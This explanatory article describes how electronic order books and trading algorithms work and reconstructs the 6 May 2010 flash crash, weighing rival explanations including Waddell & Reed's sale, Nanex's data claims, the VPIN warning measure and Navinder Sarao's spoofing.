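# Algorithmic trading, flash crashes and the aggregate risk of many reliable agents

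## How electronic markets work and how algorithms came to dominate them

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets, determining with little or no human involvement whether and when to send an order, at what price and for how much. Such programs now do most of the trading on major exchanges. Their owners test them one at a time, but together they have produced flash crashes. These are large price falls that happen within minutes or seconds, mostly reverse soon afterwards and are not explained by news about the assets' value. The best documented flash crash happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. Economists and regulators have argued since then about whether automation makes markets more fragile. The debate now extends to trading agents built on modern AI and to other large populations of AI agents that are each reliable when tested alone.

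### The limit order book

Most exchanges run a limit order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders ranked by price and then by arrival time. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price its sender will accept. If nobody will trade at that price yet, the order waits in the book, as a bid if it is to buy or an offer if it is to sell. A market order specifies only a quantity and trades immediately against the best waiting orders, whatever their prices.

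Suppose the book for a share looks like this:

| Shares bid for | Price | Shares on offer |
|---|---|---|
| | $100.03 | 400 |
| | $100.02 | 300 |
| | $100.01 | 200 |
| 200 | $100.00 | |
| 300 | $99.99 | |
| 400 | $99.98 | |
| 600 | $99.97 | |
| 500 | $99.96 | |

Someone now sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The exchange's computer matches it with bids for 200 shares at $100.00, 300 at $99.99, 400 at $99.98 and 100 at $99.97. The seller receives an average of $99.986 a share, or $14 less in total than if all the shares had sold at $100.00. The best bid has fallen three cents to $99.97, with 500 shares left at that price, although nobody has changed their opinion of the company.

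Depth is the quantity waiting in the book at or near the current price. The sale in the example cut the depth on the buying side from 2,000 shares to 1,000. Price impact is how far a given quantity of buying or selling moves the price, here three cents for 1,000 shares. If every bid had been half as large, the same order would have taken all five, and the next seller would have had to accept a price below $99.96. A market has liquidity when traders can buy or sell a large quantity quickly without moving the price much. Liquidity depends on the current depth and on how quickly new limit orders refill the book after a trade.

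Economists estimate price impact from records of trades. Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's research blog, does so for US government bonds (Treasuries) with a regression for each day:

Δp = a + λq + e

Here Δp is the change in price over one minute, q is the volume that buyers initiated in that minute minus the volume that sellers initiated, and e is the part of the price change that order flow doesn't explain. The slope λ is the price impact. Between October 2019 and September 2025, the price impact for the ten-year note peaked around 17 March 2020, 16 March 2023 and 9 April 2025, in the weeks of the pandemic sell-off, the US regional bank failures and the American tariff announcements. Price impact therefore varies with market conditions, and a trader who relies on a measurement from a calm month will underestimate it when markets are turbulent.

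The E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract on the main index of large American companies, trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the rules of its order book in 2010. Orders at better prices traded first, and at the same price, earlier orders traded first. Prices moved in steps, or ticks, of 0.25 index points. Everyone could see the quantities waiting up to ten ticks either side of the last trade, but not who had placed the orders.

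A limit order trades immediately, up to its limit, if that limit is set at a price already available in the book. This gives the sender most of the speed of a market order with some protection against a very bad price. Limit orders, including both those that traded immediately and those that waited, carried over 90% of E-mini volume in the days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. Small traders relied on that price protection much less, with only 65% of their trades coming from limit orders, compared with more than 99% for the most active professional accounts.

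A stop-loss order to sell stays inactive until the price falls to a level its owner has chosen, and then typically becomes a market order. An investor who holds the share in the example might set a stop at $99.98. The sale of 1,000 shares would trigger it, and the investor's order would reach a book that had just lost half its depth.

Only part of share trading takes place on public order books. *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026), by the exchange operator Cboe, reports that US volume averaged a record 17.6 billion shares a day in 2025, with 50.6% traded off the exchanges, in private venues or directly with dealers. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, reported that about 75–80% of EU equity volume traded on order books between 2022 and 2025. Dealers who trade privately still base their prices largely on the public books, so a fall in public prices affects their customers too.

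### Index futures and exchange-traded funds

Two instruments let people trade the whole stock market at once. One is the stock-index future, a contract whose payoff depends on the level of an index at a set date. The E-mini, which the CME introduced in 1997, pays $50 for each index point, so one contract was worth about $50,000 in May 2010 and one tick $12.50. It expires four times a year and settles in cash, so no shares change hands. Investors use it to bet on the market or to hedge, that is, to offset the risk of shares they already own. Kirilenko and colleagues note that it attracts the highest dollar volume of any US equity-index product, and cite earlier research showing that its price tends to reflect new information about the stock market first.

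An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of assets, and its own shares trade on an exchange like those of any company. The best-known ETF, which has the ticker symbol SPY, holds the shares in the S&P 500. An investor can own much the same thing in three forms: the future, the fund or the 500 separate shares. Each form has its own order books, and the exchanges' rules don't require the prices to agree, but traders keep them close because they can profit from the differences.

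### What the algorithms do and what their owners test

An execution algorithm splits a large order into small ones and sends them over time. A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares would push the price far down with a single market order, so its broker's program sells a few hundred at a time and lets the order book refill in between. One common design aims at the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the day's average price with each trade counted by its size, and so sells more when the market is busy. Another minimises implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when the investor decided to trade and the average price obtained, which often means selling faster at the start. Others trade a fixed percentage of the market's most recent volume. Greenwich (2021), a consultancy, found that the three most popular strategies in US shares in 2020 were VWAP, implementation shortfall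 (20% of algorithmic volume) and "dark only", which sends orders solely to private venues that do not display them.

Before releasing an execution algorithm, its owner typically runs it on data from past trading days and compares the average price it gets with the benchmark. The owner also checks that the algorithm completes its order and stays within limits on size and price. But recorded markets don't react to the simulated orders, so the owner has to assume a price impact, and the natural choice is the impact measured on ordinary days.

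A market maker, by contrast, offers both to buy and to sell, earns the difference between the two prices, and keeps its holdings small. In the example above, a program that buys at $100.00 and sells at $100.01 makes a cent a share. It loses money when it has bought a lot just before the price falls, so it lowers or withdraws its bids as its holdings grow. The owner tests whether the program's gains outweigh its losses and whether its holdings stay within their limit. The owner also tests whether it cancels its orders fast enough when prices jump or a data feed fails, so a program that leaves the market promptly in a crisis passes.

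Arbitrage means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the same or an equivalent asset where it is more expensive. If the E-mini trades at a price equivalent to an index level of 1,150 while SPY trades at the equivalent of 1,151, a program can buy the future, sell the fund and lock in about one index point, less costs. Its buying raises the lower price and its selling lowers the higher one, until the gap is too small to be worth trading. The tests for this strategy are whether past price gaps exceeded trading costs and whether the program can complete both trades before prices move. If it completes only one, the owner gains or loses as the market moves.

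EU supervisors also expect firms to retest after every material change and to show that their systems can handle twice the message or trade volume of the previous six months, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. These tests mostly leave out the behaviour of other programs, even those at the same firm. The Federal Reserve's *Principal Trading Firm Activity in Treasury Cash Markets* (2020) measured "self-trading", in which one of a firm's independent algorithms unknowingly trades with another. It made up 5.4% of volume between April and December 2019 on the electronic platforms where dealers and trading firms exchange Treasuries. These trades do little harm by themselves, but they show how separately a firm's programs run.

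### High-frequency traders

A high-frequency trader (HFT) is a firm or account whose programs trade very often, within fractions of a second, and hold positions briefly. The term describes a style of trading that includes both market making and arbitrage. It mostly excludes execution algorithms for long-term investors, because these build up or run down a position without returning to the starting position.

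Measuring this requires a rule, and studies use different ones. Kirilenko and colleagues classified accounts by their behaviour. They looked at more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini in early May 2010 and picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding only small positions. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, end its days with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its daily volume, and keep its minute-by-minute holdings within a much tighter band. They called the 16 most active qualifying accounts High Frequency Traders. These accounts did 34% of all trading. About 189 others, which they called Market Makers, did 10%.

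In about half of their volume, the 16 HFT accounts traded against orders that were already waiting, which uses up depth. The slower Market Makers did so in 35% of theirs. The HFT accounts were therefore not simply faster market makers, and counting HFT volume as liquidity that other investors can use is a mistake, at least in this market.

European law instead defines high-frequency trading by three features, set out in ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021): infrastructure meant to minimise delays, such as computers placed next to the exchange's own; a system that initiates or executes individual orders without human intervention; and a high rate of messages, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations. The threshold for a high rate is an average of two messages a second in one instrument or four a second across all instruments on a venue.

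Estimates of high-frequency trading depend heavily on the rule used to identify it. ESMA's *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014) applied two rules to the same data, covering 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. The first counted only firms that specialise in high-frequency trading and attributed 24% of the value traded to high-frequency traders (HFTs). The second classified each firm stock by stock according to how it traded, which also included the fast desks inside investment banks, and raised the share to 43%. HFTs' share of the number of orders was 58% under the first rule and 76% under the second, as WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reported. Their share of orders was far above their share of trading under both rules because they cancel or replace so many orders before anyone trades with them. Much of the depth in a modern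 order book can disappear in milliseconds.

### From trading floors to programs

For most of the twentieth century, people traded on the floors of the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago futures exchanges by calling out or signalling their prices. In New York, a "specialist" oversaw each stock and had a duty to keep its market orderly. Designated market makers have since replaced the specialists and still work on the floor, partly by hand and partly by computer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* calls the floor an anomaly among stock exchanges that are otherwise entirely electronic. When the pandemic closed the floor in 2020, the exchange continued with electronic trading alone. Once orders travelled as electronic messages, programs could send them as easily as people could. Automated trading firms entered the Treasury market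 in the early 2000s, and by January 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission described high-frequency trading (HFT) as "a dominant component of the current market structure", as quoted on the teaching page *High-Frequency Trading*.

The official figures measure different things. ESMA's 2021 report collected data from 52 European trading venues and used the legal definitions. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019), by Haynes and Roberts, economists at the US futures regulator, divided CME volume by whether each order came from an automated system or a manual trader. The Federal Reserve counted a type of firm, the principal trading firm, which trades with its own money and usually by algorithm. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, surveys the currency market every three years, and *The FX trade execution landscape* (BIS, 2025) gives the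 share of trading that is electronic in any way.

| Market | Period | Share of trading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU shares | 2018–2019 | HFT: about 60% | ESMA |
| US share-index futures | 2014–16, then 2016–18 | Automated: 71.6%, then 73.7% | Haynes and Roberts |
| US currency futures | 2014–16, then 2016–18 | Automated: 82.7%, then 84.4% | Haynes and Roberts |
| US interest-rate futures | 2014–16, then 2016–18 | Automated: 66.8%, then 71.2% | Haynes and Roberts |
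| US metals futures | 2014–16, then 2016–18 | Automated: 54.1%, then 67.6% | Haynes and Roberts |
| US agricultural futures | 2014–16, then 2016–18 | Automated: 48.5%, then 55.5% | Haynes and Roberts |
| Treasuries, electronic interdealer platforms | April–December 2019 | Principal trading firms: 61% | Federal Reserve |
| Treasuries, whole cash market | April–December 2019 | Principal trading firms: 21% | Federal Reserve |
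| Currencies, worldwide | April 2025 | Electronic: 59% | BIS |

The futures series is the most useful for measuring growth because it applies one definition to one exchange over time. Automation rose in every major product group, most of all in metals and energy, where people had still been doing a large part of the work. In financial contracts it was already close to levelling off. The rise in HFT's European share from 43% in 2013 to about 60% in 2018–2019 is weak evidence of how fast HFT grew, because the two figures use different definitions and samples.

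In Europe, the use of algorithms is more uneven outside shares. ESMA found that almost no bond trading was algorithmic until mid-2019, but that the algorithmic share peaked at around 80% in the third quarter of that year, with hardly any of it high-frequency. Such a large jump within months is hard to explain by changed trading habits alone. In derivatives, around 70% of European trades were still non-algorithmic at the end of 2019, roughly the reverse of the split on the CME.

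The commonly cited figures for US shares are less well supported. *Beyond the Data*, a trade-press article in The TRADE, puts algorithmic trading at 60–73% of volume and attributes the range to estimates by JP Morgan and Bloomberg in a BIS survey. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts HFT alone at just over half. Its range for Europe, 24% to 43%, matches ESMA's for May 2013, so its estimates may be older than they appear. There is little doubt that algorithms do most US share trading, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

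The figures from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover electronic trading, which is a broader category than algorithmic trading. A dealer who clicks on a price on a screen trades electronically without any algorithm. The currency market turned over $9.6 trillion a day, according to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). The 59% of currency trading that was electronic is better read as an upper limit on the algorithmic share than as an estimate of it. That figure has hardly changed since the previous survey three years earlier. Currency trading also has no central exchange, and dealers match more than 80% of their customers' trades internally, where other traders can't see them. In Treasuries, trading between dealers and their clients was also 59% electronic in May 2026, according to the consultancy Crisil Coalition Greenwich. The shift extends beyond rich countries. Moneycontrol's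 *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reported that algorithms now account for over half of the volume in shares on India's National Stock Exchange, after their share rose fourfold within a decade.

### Why firms automated

The simplest reason is cost. A human trader draws a salary and can work only a handful of large orders at a time, while a program can work hundreds. Splitting an order also saves money. The seller in the earlier example gave up $14 by selling 1,000 shares at once. By selling 100 shares at a time and waiting for the bid at $100.00 to refill after each sale, the seller would have given up little or nothing, provided the price did not drift down in the meantime. A program can easily do this all day across many stocks, which would be tedious for people.

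Speed matters because the earliest order at a given price trades first, so a market maker who reaches a new price level sooner gets more of the trades there. Haynes and Roberts found that the share of volume from orders that waited less than a tenth of a second in the book kept rising between 2016 and 2018, even in contracts where the level of automation was flat. In many products, the larger automated traders typically held positions for well under a day, and often for under a minute.

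Competition then made speed necessary, at least for traders who post prices. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $100.01 when news arrives that makes them worth $100.05. Unless the market maker cancels the stale offer in time, a faster trader can buy at $100.01, and the market maker loses four cents a share. Economists call this stale quote sniping. A slower market maker loses money this way repeatedly, and can respond by buying faster equipment, quoting a wider gap between bid and offer, or leaving the market.

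The E-mini data fit this account. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when the high-frequency accounts were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and was still higher 20 seconds later. The same accounts bought a disproportionate share of the last contracts on offer at a price just before the price rose. These patterns do not prove that the faster side was winning, because the researchers could see completed trades but not the cancelled orders that would show who lost each race.

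This kind of race is expensive, and it reduces the number of competitors. Haynes and Roberts counted 32% fewer large traders in gold futures in 2016–2018 than in the two years before, 29% fewer in silver and 25% fewer in crude oil. Ten principal trading firms accounted for 43% of volume on the Treasury platforms that the Federal Reserve studied. A few respondents to ESMA's consultation concluded that only the largest participants could keep up with the "arms race", and that it was concentrating risk in a small number of firms.

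## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini lost nearly 5% of its value in three and a half minutes and regained it in about ten. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent. No news about the companies explained any of this. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, released the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September 2010. People have since disputed the report's explanation more than its timeline.

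### A nervous morning and a large sale

The market was already falling that morning. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, blamed worsening economic news from Europe, where investors feared that Greece would default on its debt. According to his *Crash Cart* (2010), volume and volatility were very high and sellers had trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini's book fell from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by the early afternoon.

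At 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. (Kirilenko and colleagues mislabel this time as Central when they quote the joint report, but their own calculations start the fall at 1:32 p.m. Central, which is the same moment.) No trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a day since the start of the year. The execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, so it sold faster when trading volume rose.

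The early buyers included HFTs and other short-term intermediaries, as well as investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought contracts while selling SPY or individual shares, which moved part of the selling into the stock market. The HFTs did not intend to keep their contracts. Shortly before the worst of the fall, they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had built up, and the price dropped further as they sold. From the start of 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini and SPY each fell about 3%.

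### Fourteen seconds of rapid trading and a five-second pause

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, HFTs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. They were mostly trading with each other, which the joint report called a "hot potato" effect. Volume was enormous in those seconds, but almost nobody was buying contracts to hold for more than a moment.

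By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. Those contracts were worth roughly $55 million at the time, so one more sale of ordinary institutional size could have used up all the remaining bids.

The CME's computer then halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a safeguard called Stop Logic, which was designed for when one stop-loss order triggers another. It halted trading if the next trades in such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or 24 ticks. During the halt, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match any. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did at the start of the day.

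Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. According to the joint report, the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08 p.m. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) puts the full recovery at 2:55. Waddell & Reed's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising.

### The second collapse, in single shares and funds

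Some individual companies and exchange-traded funds hit their lowest prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically by then, so few bids remained in their order books. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them small investors' stop-loss orders that the earlier fall had triggered. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Other trades took place at prices that were far too high, with Apple selling for almost $100,000 a share.

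These absurd prices came from placeholder quotes, called stub quotes. Market makers in US shares often had to keep both a bid and an offer in the book, but the rules then didn't require either to be near the market price. A firm that preferred not to trade could comply with a bid at one cent and an offer near $100,000. These quotes were normally harmless because many better orders stood ahead of them. But when all the real bids in a share had gone, the best bid left for a market order to sell was one cent.

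Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. The cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. An investor whose stop-loss order sold shares at 61% below the earlier price got them back, while one whose order sold at 59% below did not.

Cancelling trades could also hurt people who had bought during the crash. Suppose a trader bought shares at $10 that had been worth $40 a few minutes earlier, then resold them at $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase, which was 75% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 25% below it. The trader would then have to buy shares at $40 to cover the sale, turning an apparent profit of $20 a share into a loss of $10.

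### What the account records show

The joint report drew on an early version of the study that Kirilenko and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017. Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's record of every regular trade in the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May, during stock-market hours and shortly afterwards. The record included each trade's buying and selling accounts, price, quantity, time to the second, and which side's order had been waiting in the book.

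They picked out the 16 High Frequency Traders and the slower Market Makers from their behaviour on 3, 4 and 5 May only. The tightest of their criteria required an account's holdings to stay close to where they would end the day. Write NP for the account's net position at the end of each of the day's 405 minutes, and Vol for the number of contracts it traded that day. The account had to satisfy

√[ (1/405) × Σ ((NPₜ − NP₄₀₅) / Vol)² ] ≤ 0.5%

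on average over the three days. An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore typically stray about 50 contracts from its closing position.

Kirilenko and colleagues sensibly kept both groups' labels on 6 May, regardless of how the traders behaved that day. If they had also required small holdings on the day of the crash, they would have excluded any trader who broke with old habits under pressure, and would have almost guaranteed the finding that habits had not changed.

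They classified the remaining accounts separately for each day. Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts were Small Traders. Larger accounts whose net purchases or sales were at least 15% of their own volume were Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers, probably institutions investing for longer periods. The rest were Opportunistic Traders, a mixed group that included arbitrageurs.

| Category | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
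|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 16 HFT accounts traded about three-quarters more contracts than usual, even though their share of volume fell, because total volume more than doubled, from an average of 2.4 million contracts to 5.1 million. Other traders were also selling fast. On ordinary days the HFT accounts had made 55% of the last sales at a price just before it dropped. On 6 May they made 39%, while the Opportunistic traders' share rose from 21% to 34%.

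The intermediaries could not have absorbed the selling even if they had behaved perfectly. Over the four days, the High Frequency Traders' combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, long or short, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500. During the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to offset their purchases.

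To test whether the groups changed their behaviour, Kirilenko and colleagues ran a regression on each second of trading:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢΔpₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ

Here y is the group's total holdings and Δp is the price change in ticks, measured in the current second and in each of the previous 20. The equation also accounts for the group's latest trades and its tendency to return to small holdings. On 3–5 May, the High Frequency Traders bought about 32 contracts net in a second when the price rose by one tick, and sold as many when it fell by one. The slower Market Makers did the opposite, buying about 14 contracts when the price fell by one tick. These are only correlations, since trading and prices affect each other.

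They then added the data for 6 May and let every coefficient differ during the fall. For the High Frequency Traders, the same-second coefficient moved by 1.3 contracts, well within what chance could produce, and only one of the 20 coefficients on earlier price changes moved significantly. For the Market Makers, the same-second coefficient went from about −15 to about −1, which means they had nearly stopped buying as the price fell within the second. They also responded differently to earlier price changes.

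This is the basis for the paper's best-known finding, that HFTs' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. The finding holds, but the standard error on that 1.3 is about seven contracts, so the data can't rule out a change of 14 contracts in either direction, nearly half the normal response. The finding also applies only to the fall. In the recovery, the HFT coefficient dropped from about +31 to about −9, which means HFTs sold as prices rose.

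The HFTs' usual behaviour could still do harm once the market could no longer absorb it. Selling 2,000 contracts was well within their normal range. On a typical day, about 500 contracts waited at the best bid alone, with many more at lower prices. By the time of the pause, there were fewer than 1,050 on the whole buying side. A 2014 draft of the study concluded that HFTs had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others.

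### The dispute over the cause

People first suspected that a typing error, or "fat finger", had added zeros to an order to sell Procter & Gamble shares. But those shares had fallen after the E-mini, and the regulators' preliminary report of 18 May found no evidence of fat-finger errors, hacking or terrorism, as Compliance Week reported.

The final report blamed the crash on the size of Waddell & Reed's sale and the way it was carried out, in a market already short of buyers. Waddell & Reed had rejected that explanation before the report came out, in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The company said that about 250 firms were trading the E-mini during the sell-off, that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily, and that the E-mini had rallied while the company was selling. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange also contested the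 regulators' conclusion, and Fortune (2016) describes it as widely criticised.

Some of this defence is weak. The company called its volume "not large relative to the overall depth of the market", yet its $4.1 billion order was bigger than all the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's book that afternoon. The order book refills, so a patient seller could still have completed the sale over several hours. The market did rally, but only during the second part of the sale. During the fall, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, and the gap between Fundamental Sellers and Fundamental Buyers was 33,944. Without the algorithm's sales, the two groups would have been roughly in balance. This is only arithmetic, since other traders would have acted differently without the algorithm, but I think it is the best evidence for the regulators' account.

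The same program went on to sell 40,000 contracts during the recovery, and the price rose anyway. This counts against a simple version of their account, because a crash requires a shortage of willing buyers as well as heavy selling.

#### Nanex and the data feeds

Nanex, a company that sells market data, also disputed the regulators' explanation, arguing that the large seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately. If all of its orders waited in the book for buyers, the seller couldn't have used up the bids. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a reply by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had obtained Waddell & Reed's own trading records. Half of the sell orders were limit orders, but the other half were market orders, which do use up waiting bids, so Nanex was wrong that the seller never submitted such orders.

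Nanex also suspected that HFTs had overloaded the exchanges' systems by flooding them with batches of orders too far from the market price to trade. The regulators looked into this "quote stuffing" and concluded in September 2010 that it was not a major factor. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, the day with the most message traffic in the CME's history up to then. Investors were nervous on both days and prices followed similar paths for much of the afternoon, but 9 August had a larger surge in messages and no flash crash. This makes message volume alone a poor explanation for the crash, but doesn't rule it out, because systems may have improved over those fifteen months.

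Aldrich and colleagues did find a problem with the data, however. Reports of some SPY trades reached the public feed later and later, and the delay began to grow at about the time the crash started. Anyone relying on that feed unknowingly saw outdated prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the trades to be labelled as late, and the recovery began right afterwards. The delay may have helped to drive buyers away, since traders who can't trust the data have good reason to stop trading. Or the rush of trading may have caused the delay. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations on this point "preliminary and tenuous". The labelling and the five-second pause also came so close together that it is unclear how much the pause contributed to the recovery.

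#### VPIN, a proposed warning signal

In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued that the crash had been visible in advance, because "toxic" order flow had been building up for hours and days. Order flow is toxic to market makers when the people trading with them know more than they do, because the market makers then keep buying just before prices fall and selling just before they rise. If this continues, the market makers leave the market.

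Their measure is the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading, or VPIN. It divides the day's trading into buckets of equal volume, in this case 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of a normal day. A bucket may take many minutes to fill in a quiet market and very few in a busy one. Within a bucket, the original method counts all the volume in a given minute as buying if the price rose during that minute, and as selling if it fell. A minute without a price change takes the label of the minute before. VPIN is then the average imbalance over the most recent n buckets:

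VPIN = (1/n) × Σ |B − S| / V

where B and S are the buying and selling volume in a bucket and V is its size. A bucket with 30,000 contracts bought and 10,000 sold has an imbalance of 0.5. In a 2011 article, Easley and colleagues wrote that VPIN for the E-mini had reached its highest level ever by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began. They proposed a futures contract on VPIN itself, so that the public could see the warning and trade on it.

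Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from E-mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They agreed that it rose on 6 May, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days in the sample, about one trading day in 23, and it reached its all-time high only after the crash.

Andersen and Bondarenko also found that VPIN rises mechanically when trading gets heavier, whatever the true imbalance. If the market is so busy that a single minute fills a whole bucket, all of that volume gets the same label, and the imbalance comes out as 1, the maximum, even if buyers and sellers were evenly matched. In a quieter market the bucket covers many minutes, some labelled buying and some selling, which partly cancel. When they used blocks of fixed volume instead of minutes, the link with trading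 volume almost disappeared and higher readings went with lower volatility, the opposite of what a warning signal should show.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate", and that independent research supported VPIN. By then they preferred a different method of separating buying from selling, bulk volume classification. That method doesn't support the claim about 6 May either, because Andersen and Bondarenko used it and counted 49 earlier days on which VPIN was above its pre-crash level. In a follow-up, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals for Market Turbulence* (2015), they used more accurate data on who was buying and who was selling. They concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because rising volatility makes the bulk method misclassify trades.

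Market makers may well have been losing money to better-informed traders that day. But the alarm went off about once a month and reached its record only after the crash, so it would not have given an exchange reason to expect one that afternoon.

#### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded the E-mini on his own from London. American prosecutors charged him with 22 counts that carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

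Sarao admitted to the methods described in the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. He and hired programmers built what the court called the Dynamic Layering Program. It placed four to six very large sell orders, one tick apart, starting at least three or four ticks above the best offer. Together they usually came to about 2,000 contracts. When the market price moved, the program moved all the orders with it, in half a second on average, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Other traders and their programs tended to treat these large sell orders as a sign that the price would fall, which let Sarao buy more cheaply.

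The court's figures cover April 2010 to April 2015, with some gaps. In that time Sarao switched the program on 3,653 times and placed 19,888 of these orders, of which only 90 traded even in part. His genuine trades made at least 1.7 times as much per contract when the program was on as when it was off, and the program earned him at least $9.7 million. On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, he traded 130,030 contracts, the fifth-highest total in the market.

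In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the CFTC. The civil settlement came to more than $38 million. The regulator's announcement, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), highlighted his admission that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book and created artificial prices on several days, including 6 May. This is much weaker than admitting that he caused the crash, and because he settled, no trial tested it. In January 2020 a judge added a year of home detention to the four months he had spent in jail after his arrest. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributed the lenient sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats.

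Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's could have moved the price enough to matter. They rebuilt the ten visible levels on each side of the E-mini's book, millisecond by millisecond. From about 2 p.m. on 6 May, far more contracts were on offer than bid for. The first four levels looked fairly balanced, and the imbalance was in the deeper levels, where Sarao's program placed its orders. But the book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

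They then examined 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, comparing the imbalance in each five-second interval with the price change in the next. Adding 2,400 contracts to the fourth to seventh levels on the selling side, a typical Sarao wall according to prosecutors, was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). By comparison, the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. The effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May. A fuller model that followed the effects for about two minutes didn't find a much larger one.

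The court's findings suggest a bigger effect, an average drop of slightly more than one tick while the program was active. One tick was about 2.5 basis points in 2010, nearly 200 times the regression estimate. The two numbers measure different things, since Sarao's program ran for about seven minutes at a time and he may have switched it on when prices were already weak. But even the court's figure is only about a two-hundredth of the fall during the crash, so it hardly matters here which number is right.

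So the direct effect of the fake orders was almost certainly too small to cause the crash. An indirect effect is harder to exclude. If some trading programs were monitoring the deep levels of the book and withdrew in response to the fake orders, the market could have lost buyers at the worst moment, and a regression on mostly ordinary days would miss it. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can disprove this. They still think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and they find the regulators' original account consistent with the data. I agree with them on both points, although nobody can confirm that account by rerunning the day.

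### Which algorithms malfunctioned

The main trading programs probably did not malfunction on 6 May 2010. Outsiders have never seen the code of most of the programs that traded that day, so some faults may have gone unnoticed, but the records don't show a program departing from its design in a way that explains the crash. The clearest technical failure was in price reporting, where late trades went out on the public feed. People at Waddell & Reed arguably made a mistake by not setting a price limit, which would have stopped the selling, but the algorithm carried out their instructions exactly.

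| Type of program | What it was designed to do | What it did on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's execution algorithm | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of recent volume, at any price | Sold about 35,000 during the fall and the rest during the recovery |
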